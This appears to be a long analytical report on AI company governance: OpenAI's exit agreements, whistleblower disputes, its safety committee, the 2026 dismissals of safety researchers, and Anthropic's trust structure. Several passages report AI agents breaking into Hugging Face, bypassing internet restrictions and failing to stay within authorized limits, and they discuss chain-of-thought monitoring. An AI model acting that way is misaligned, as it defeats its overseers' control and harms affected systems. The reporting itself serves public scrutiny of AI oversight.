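Employees had little time to get legal advice. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, according to the part of her second article that North County Cruisers republished. People who signed still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because they could sell their units only in sales the company ran. According to thezvi, in at least two of those sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million worth, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

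Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and would not sign, and the company accepted his decision. After Vox published its article, OpenAI gave up its claim to the equity of people in his position.

### What the executives said they knew

Gizmodo quotes Altman as writing that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have." He also wrote that he was genuinely embarrassed. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the equity provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for the delay.

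Vox then obtained company documents signed by Altman and Kwon. One was a separation letter that required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The blogger Hasnain quotes the letter and notes that Kwon had signed it. Gizmodo reads the documents as a sign that Altman also knew about the condition. Executives sign many standard papers without studying them, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew. But Kwon's account is hard to reconcile with a letter that stated the condition so clearly.

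On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticize it. It did not release those whose agreements also included a promise by OpenAI not to criticize them. Piper said these agreements included Sutskever's.

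OpenAI emailed some people to free them from the non-disparagement clause, but told others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than canceling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, found that his release did not cover the secrecy term. He could criticize the company but was unsure whether he could say that he had once been forbidden to, so he asked for permission and got it. Piper was still confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the restrictions for nearly everyone.

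Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organization that tests AI models, thought the clause had mattered less than people assumed. She had signed it without worrying about her equity and believed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements discouraged critics more, because they barred people from discussing anything they had seen inside the company. Researchers also feared that a company might stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their friends there.

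In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint they had filed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. OpenAI said it had already changed its exit papers and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

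Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on August 1. He asked for the revised agreements and a list of every SEC investigation of the company since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, a step that would alert the company to a report before the regulator received it, and whether OpenAI had agreed.

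### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

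The signatories argued that companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have little obligation to share it. They said employees could inform the public if confidentiality agreements didn't stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers the signatories feared involved nothing illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Congress was still considering bills to protect people who report such dangers.

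They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. A company will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. A company will support open criticism and let employees speak publicly about risks, provided they protect trade secrets.
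4. A company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first.

The second principle would have let employees send warnings like Aschenbrenner's to the directors anonymously. It might not have helped him, because several colleagues and leaders had already read his memo. OpenAI replied to the letter by pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline, but the signatories had also asked for access to regulators and an outside body, and for anonymity that employees could verify themselves.

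Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers need some protection but called the letter a serious mistake. In posts that thezvi reproduces, he argued that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be dangerous, and that the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He also feared that it would damage trust between colleagues. He said AI companies had long let employees talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later expose a launch.

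Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues there had asked for her views on launches, knowing she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, replied that the public had no other way to check whether companies kept their promises. He wrote that the teams carrying out OpenAI's safety framework might not get enough time to do it properly and would have nobody outside the company to tell. In July, *The Washington Post* published a similar complaint from employees, who said OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. OpenAI told the newspaper it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

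Achiam's objection is strongest against the fourth principle. The third protects trade secrets, but under the fourth, employees need only avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. The signatories also did not define when a process has failed. If a board investigates a warning carefully and decides the employee is wrong, the employee may see this as a failure and go public. If the board was right, the company has lost its secrets over a false alarm. A mistaken warning to the board takes only time to check, so the case for the second principle holds even if most warnings prove unfounded.

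Two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, defended the fourth principle as a way to make companies build a proper internal route for raising concerns, because once one existed, staff would have to use it first. thezvi supports the first three principles but thinks the fourth would do more harm than good. He would rather leave employees to break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he thinks companies should at least promise not to sue or blacklist them.

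The signatories described no particular incident, an omission Platformer questioned in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Some may have kept quiet because of the agreements they were protesting. But Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, and had signed because any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust.

### The teams OpenAI dissolved

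In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up." He also described a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what employees could publish.

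This count came from one critic, who could not speak for everyone who had left. He acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, and it had formed a new safety committee in May. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears of human extinction overblown, and on that view OpenAI lost little of importance when the staff left.

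OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, that autumn. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that OpenAI had grown less interested in research and more interested in products while she was there. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. Press reports from the time say Superalignment ended in May 2024, so her recollection or the newspaper's summary is probably wrong about that date.

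OpenAI let members of the team look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without such work.

During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Leike would probably have disagreed with part of that answer, since his team had complained that it could not get more computing power for its safety research.

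## OpenAI's safety committee and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). At first the committee could only advise the board. By October 2026, when three dismissed safety researchers addressed a letter to it, the committee had the power to stop the release of any OpenAI model.

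### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The committee began with nine members. Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) lists four directors, including Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and five employees who led technical teams. The employees knew the models far better than most directors did, but they worked for Altman. Two had resigned over his removal by the board, and the other three had signed the letter demanding his return. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Observer that she did not expect the other members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice."

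The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and report to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. An executive with a complaint like Sutskever's, that Altman was misleading colleagues about safety reviews, would have sent it to a group that included Altman.

After its review, the committee recommended restructuring itself. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the new committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman ten months earlier; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. Senior managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

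It is unclear whether the safety committee's four members could stop a release if the rest of the board disagreed. The answer is probably in the board resolution of September 15, 2024, that set out the committee's powers. OpenAI has kept the resolution private, and Not For Private Gain still included a request for it two years later.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025, because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies these beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity." Both offices agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of them about the safety committee.

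The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, but OpenAI Group trains and sells the models. Because a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over the managers of another, the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires a contract between the two organizations that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not made the contract public, but it must send the attorney general a copy and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

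The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own safety framework would permit it. If the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that applies the framework, finds that a model is below the danger threshold, the committee can still block the release, perhaps because its members doubt that the tests were good enough. The agreements specifically mention halting releases, but not halting training runs or internal tests, where a capable model can also do harm. However, the committee oversees "model development and deployment," so its approval right may cover these too, depending on the wording of the contract.

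In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only threats to human existence. That description would include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

Kolter receives the regular papers of the Group's directors and any further safety information they are given, and he may attend every meeting of their board and its committees. He can stop a model he has doubts about, but he relies on others for the information that would raise those doubts.

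### How far the committee is from the shareholders

The California memorandum applies the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions to everything committee members do in that role, so they may not allow the release of a dangerous model because a delay would cost investors money. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if they did.

But the Foundation is a large shareholder, with about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. It will receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, which could influence the committee's decisions about releases. The committee's members would not receive the money themselves, and the rule forbids them to consider "any other interest." Still, the Foundation has promised $25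 billion for work that includes curing diseases, so a conscientious director could come to see a higher share price as part of the mission.

The mission can also support either side of an argument about a release. A director who believes a model will speed up medical research may sincerely think humanity loses by waiting. The rule removes investors' losses from the discussion, but the directors must still weigh the danger against the benefit.

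The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on keeping their two sets of duties apart. Outside lawyers and the Group's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He sits only on the Foundation's board, so his appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for one more such director within a year. A day after joining, he wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

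Directors rarely say such things about their own industry. The OpenAI Foundation said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in model evaluations or matters involving OpenAI.

### The releases the committee delayed

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also held up a release, and that nobody had pushed back.

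By asking for more data and making the company wait for it, the committee is checking what management says, which is more than Boeing's directors did before the second 737 MAX crash. But Kolter did not identify the models or the reasons for the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether they dealt with serious dangers or missing paperwork. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up anything they badly wanted.

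### Warnings before the July incident

Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing *The New York Times*, say two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, they gave this warning months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

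If that account is right, the executives responded to a safety warning on commercial grounds. The mission-only rule applies to the directors and the committee, but not to executives who handle a warning themselves. It would have applied if the warning had gone to the committee.

At the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were right about what better monitoring could achieve. It is weaker evidence that monitors built in the spring would have worked as well, because OpenAI designed the new ones knowing what had happened.

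In a letter to Altman on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation, and whether anyone had rejected or failed to carry out its recommendations. He wanted answers by September 24. A court would ask the same questions about directors' oversight.

In August, Representative Greg Casar led the House Democrats in requesting information from OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the company's answer "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of the incident. According to the later letter, the answer also left out the two employees' warnings.

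### GPT-6 Astra and the pauses in training

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, tested the safety framework within weeks of the break-in. On August 10, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* that the company could not rule out that the model had "critical cyber capabilities." Critical is the framework's highest danger level. In cybersecurity, it roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

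OpenAI paused some training and testing. On August 18 it also announced that it would rewrite the framework and add new monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, and began the release two days later.

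OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios reported on September 1, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. It also reported, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), that the company had earlier slowed the release to allow more safety testing.

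Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for slowing down but criticizes it for designating Astra as Critical before finishing the update to its framework. The framework, last updated in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI had said that it would add them before any model reached that level. Because it had not done so, it had to work out the protections under pressure to release. The point of writing rules early is that people choose them before they know how much a delay will cost, although one can argue that nobody can design good safeguards for a model before seeing what it does.

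In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the earlier document's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it largely applies to models used outside the company. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the stricter promises in the earlier document have less legal force.

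An incident on September 20 led to a further pause that month, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

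| Decision | Occasion | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two releases delayed, by spring 2026 | Not public | The committee formally requested both delays |
| Slower work on GPT-6 Astra, August | Possible critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI announced it; the committee's part is unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra released with limits, September | Critical level confirmed | OpenAI announced it; the committee's part is unclear |
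| Wider pause in training and testing, September | An agent got around limits on its internet access | OpenAI announced it; the directors' part is unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Failures in internal safety tests | Reports attribute it to the company; the directors' part is unclear |

It matters who decided on the pauses. If the committee ordered them, the structure that the attorneys general negotiated was working within a year. If the executives acted alone, their restraint is still welcome, but it lasts only while they remain willing. Executives may also have held a model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. In that case, the committee would have had a large effect that a count of its orders would miss.

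The pauses also suggest that commercial pressure does not always win. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a newer model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. But the company may have acted out of self-interest, since it was facing several official inquiries and another break-in would have been very expensive. Concern for safety would have led to the same decision, and the public evidence cannot show which motive was behind it.

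### The dismissal over "adult mode"

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January, before any of these incidents. She had told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode," a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She feared that it would harm some users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep it away from teenagers.

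The stated reason for Beiermeister's dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper that the allegation was absolutely false. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The timing alone proves little. An executive can be right about a product and still have mistreated a colleague, and a company can use a weak complaint to remove someone who opposes its plans. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need the complaint, the evidence for it, and some idea of how OpenAI handled similar complaints against people who had not opposed a launch. Kolter's description of the committee's work suggests that it could have considered her objection, because the objection concerned users' mental health and safety.

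### Three researchers and a leak

The dismissals that drew the most attention came at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organization that examined the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to a manageable speed, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it.

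Korbak and Balesni specialized in monitorability. Many recent models work through a task by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people or other software can read for signs of misbehavior. A model that does more of this reasoning internally may be faster or more capable, but it leaves less to read. The two researchers wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could see.

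The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and then, after OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

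By Balesni's account, a warning about monitorability had therefore reached at least one director. Balesni had also gone through his managers, as Aschenbrenner's critics said Aschenbrenner should have done.

Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI through METR, which hired him as a contractor to help analyze the records of the break-in. Korbak's job therefore required him to deal with Greenblatt, and he said they communicated on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, a private messaging app. How much METR should see was already contentious. Korbak worried that it would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside organizations from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

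On September 1, the news site *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused," though he too worried about a race toward models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' messages with him. They found some of these chats were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything to *The Information*, and the researchers deny having given confidential information to anyone outside the company.

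### The company's grounds and the researchers' replies

OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies" on handling sensitive information. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The table lists the reasons they say they heard.

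| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including by disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice in the industry |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, including by disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
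| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI's later comments answered only part of this. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, which leaves it unclear why Wang was dismissed. When Forlini asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR. This conflicts with what Korbak says his managers told him, unless the company objected to how he passed on information rather than to whom he was talking.

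Korbak believes OpenAI's real reason for firing him was his warnings about monitorability. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that he had raised them for months, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concern. He also posted that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

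### The letter to the committee

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and an advisory council on OpenAI's mission. They said they were writing to those bodies because the bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They did not ask for their jobs back.

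Korbak and colleagues also wrote in the letter that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while Korbak was working with METR. If so, he may have broken a rule that did not exist when he began, or one that nobody had explained to him. OpenAI contradicts this account by describing its policies as "clear". Reading the policies would show which account is right.

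The researchers had heard a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond. Altman similarly had little chance to respond when the board removed him in 2023.

OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter," but did not describe it. They wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter about monitorability and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

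The researchers had written to a committee of directors, but management gave the public answer. That statement contained no response from Kolter or the other members, who may have considered the letter separately. The committee can require safety measures, but the agreements with the attorneys general do not expressly let it review dismissals, and executives could argue that employment decisions are outside its scope. The committee still has good reason to care about the dismissals, because if employees are afraid to report what they see, it will receive worse information about every model it reviews.

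On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Casar sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety organizations, and asked it to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Finally, they asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

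By then, OpenAI had announced a pilot project in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. This counts against the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. However, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Why outsiders cannot tell which account is right

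Both explanations fit the known sequence of events. A company that had lost a valuable secret might look for the source, find employees talking to the man it suspected on an unapproved app with disappearing messages, and lose trust in them even without proof that they had leaked anything. A company tired of employees pressing for outside access might equally use a leak investigation to get rid of them. OpenAI may also have had mixed motives, finding a real violation and punishing it more harshly because of who had committed it.

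The disappearing messages make it harder to determine whether the researchers kept to what they had permission to discuss. The lost messages would have either helped to clear them or proved OpenAI's case. Greenblatt's account is only a partial substitute, because OpenAI suspected him too.

OpenAI may have fair reasons for saying so little, such as the researchers' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit, or the danger of revealing more of the secret it was protecting. thezvi acknowledges that silence can be justified but thinks the company's history warrants suspicion. thezvi also recalls that Aschenbrenner could tell the public exactly what OpenAI had accused him of. Those details made OpenAI look worse. A company that learned from that experience would say less the next time, whether or not it was in the right.

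Some evidence favors OpenAI, since the researchers had criticized the company openly for months while keeping their jobs. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI dismissed people merely for alarming posts, it could have acted sooner. But tolerating posts is a much smaller concession for a company than helping auditors see its internal records, which was the subject of the dispute with Korbak.

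The researchers were warning about the internal design of OpenAI's models, which the company has a legitimate interest in hiding from competitors. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it still excluded information about model architectures because of the risk of leaks. But it is difficult to explain to an outside expert why a design will make a model harder to monitor without saying something about the design, so an employee could break a secrecy rule while raising a sound concern in good faith.

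How OpenAI treated other employees would be more informative than further statements from either side. The security team questioned people besides these three. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the case for retaliation would be stronger, especially if they had been less outspoken. If OpenAI dismissed or disciplined everyone who had done the same thing, its explanation would be more credible. The authorization that Balesni says he received and the text of the policies in force that summer would also help. OpenAI has all of this evidence, and its directors could ask to see it without making it public.

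Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage other people from speaking. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organizations and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and the colleagues are unnamed, but it is easy to believe. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say less to everybody. If OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule, this fear alone gives it a reason to explain the rule.

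### Culture and written rules

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, has argued that a company's culture matters more than its rules. The 2026 cases partly support this. OpenAI had a safety framework, a hotline and a committee that could halt releases, yet executives reportedly told two employees who warned about monitoring that the tests had to move fast. A committee's formal power helps little if the people below it treat a warning as an obstacle to the schedule. Boeing's reformed board likewise got better reports, but the factory did not improve much.

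In their note about the dismissals, OpenAI's leaders described the company's debates about safety as daily, spirited and often highly critical, and called them essential to making the right decisions. The three researchers wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week they were dismissed.

Their experience also supports having written rules. Employees who rely on an informal understanding with their managers have no proof of what was allowed if the managers change their minds, and they can be dismissed in October for behavior that was normal in August. Written rules on which channels employees may use, what they may tell an auditor and who can give permission protect employees as well as the company's secrets. The researchers asked OpenAI to publish such rules for work with outside safety organizations, and thezvi called them a key early test of the company's good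 faith. In their note of October 9, the research leaders endorsed such work but did not set out the rules.

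## Anthropic's trust and its departing researchers

A nonprofit controls OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, instead let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of Anthropic, choose most of the company's directors. The founders had already made Anthropic a public benefit corporation but thought this was not enough because, as Anthropic explained, that legal form does not make directors directly accountable to non-shareholders affected by their decisions.

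### Who the trustees are and whom they appoint

The trust is supposed to have five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. The others include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on OpenAI's safety committee, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

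Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic," as Anthropic puts it, so the company has a say in who oversees it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the company's prospectus as saying that the arrangements minimize the trustees' exposure to its financial performance. That would be consistent with paying them a fixed fee but hard to reconcile with paying them in shares.

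The trustees vote as a unit, using a single share. It belongs to one of the five share classes that NDTV Profit and thezvi describe, based on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats | No |
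| T | The trust | Elects and removes the directors in the trust's seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters only | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Generally none | Yes |

The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that quotes the company's charter, dates the final stage of this increase to November 2024. But the trust did not fully use its power for almost a year and a half. Its choices could not have formed a majority until it appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis in April 2026. He joined Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, the software executive Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The Amodeis and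 Razavi appear to fill the shareholders' seats, which would have left the earlier board evenly divided between the shareholders' choices and the trust's.

The trust's weak point is the seventh seat, which it can fill only with the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Ortutay reports that the trust needs the same consent to remove that director.

Suppose the trustees want to delay a model and all seven founders want to release it. The trust can fill three seats with people who favor delay, and the founders can fill three with people who favor release, so the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trust loses the vote 4–3 and cannot replace the director without the committee's consent. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director agreeing with it.

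### How the founders and employees could overrule it

Anthropic's founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust, but according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must approve. Any one founder can therefore block the dissolution. Under the charter in force before the listing, Longterm Wiki gives the thresholds as 85% of the voting power on one route and 75% of the founders' voting stock on the other. Financial Express lists the founders' holdings as almost equal, so six of the seven would have met the 75% threshold. The new rule therefore protects the trust better, at least on the founders' side.

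Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to spend a couple of months on extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their control. The employees' incentives therefore matter. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average, and that non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Those who have pledged stock to charity, and so hold most of the Class E votes, gain less personally from a higher share price, but their charities still benefit.

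Once enough of the founders have left, their special share expires, which ends their power and makes the trust much stronger. Reuters reports that the directors will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers. If someone not committed to Anthropic's mission ever acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

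### Would the trust stop a profitable release?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of Anthropic's structure. He told Ortutay that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider more than the price. Anthropic's founders and trustees can also keep an unwanted buyer from replacing the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the prospectus's warning that the arrangement could make unwanted mergers and the removal of directors harder.

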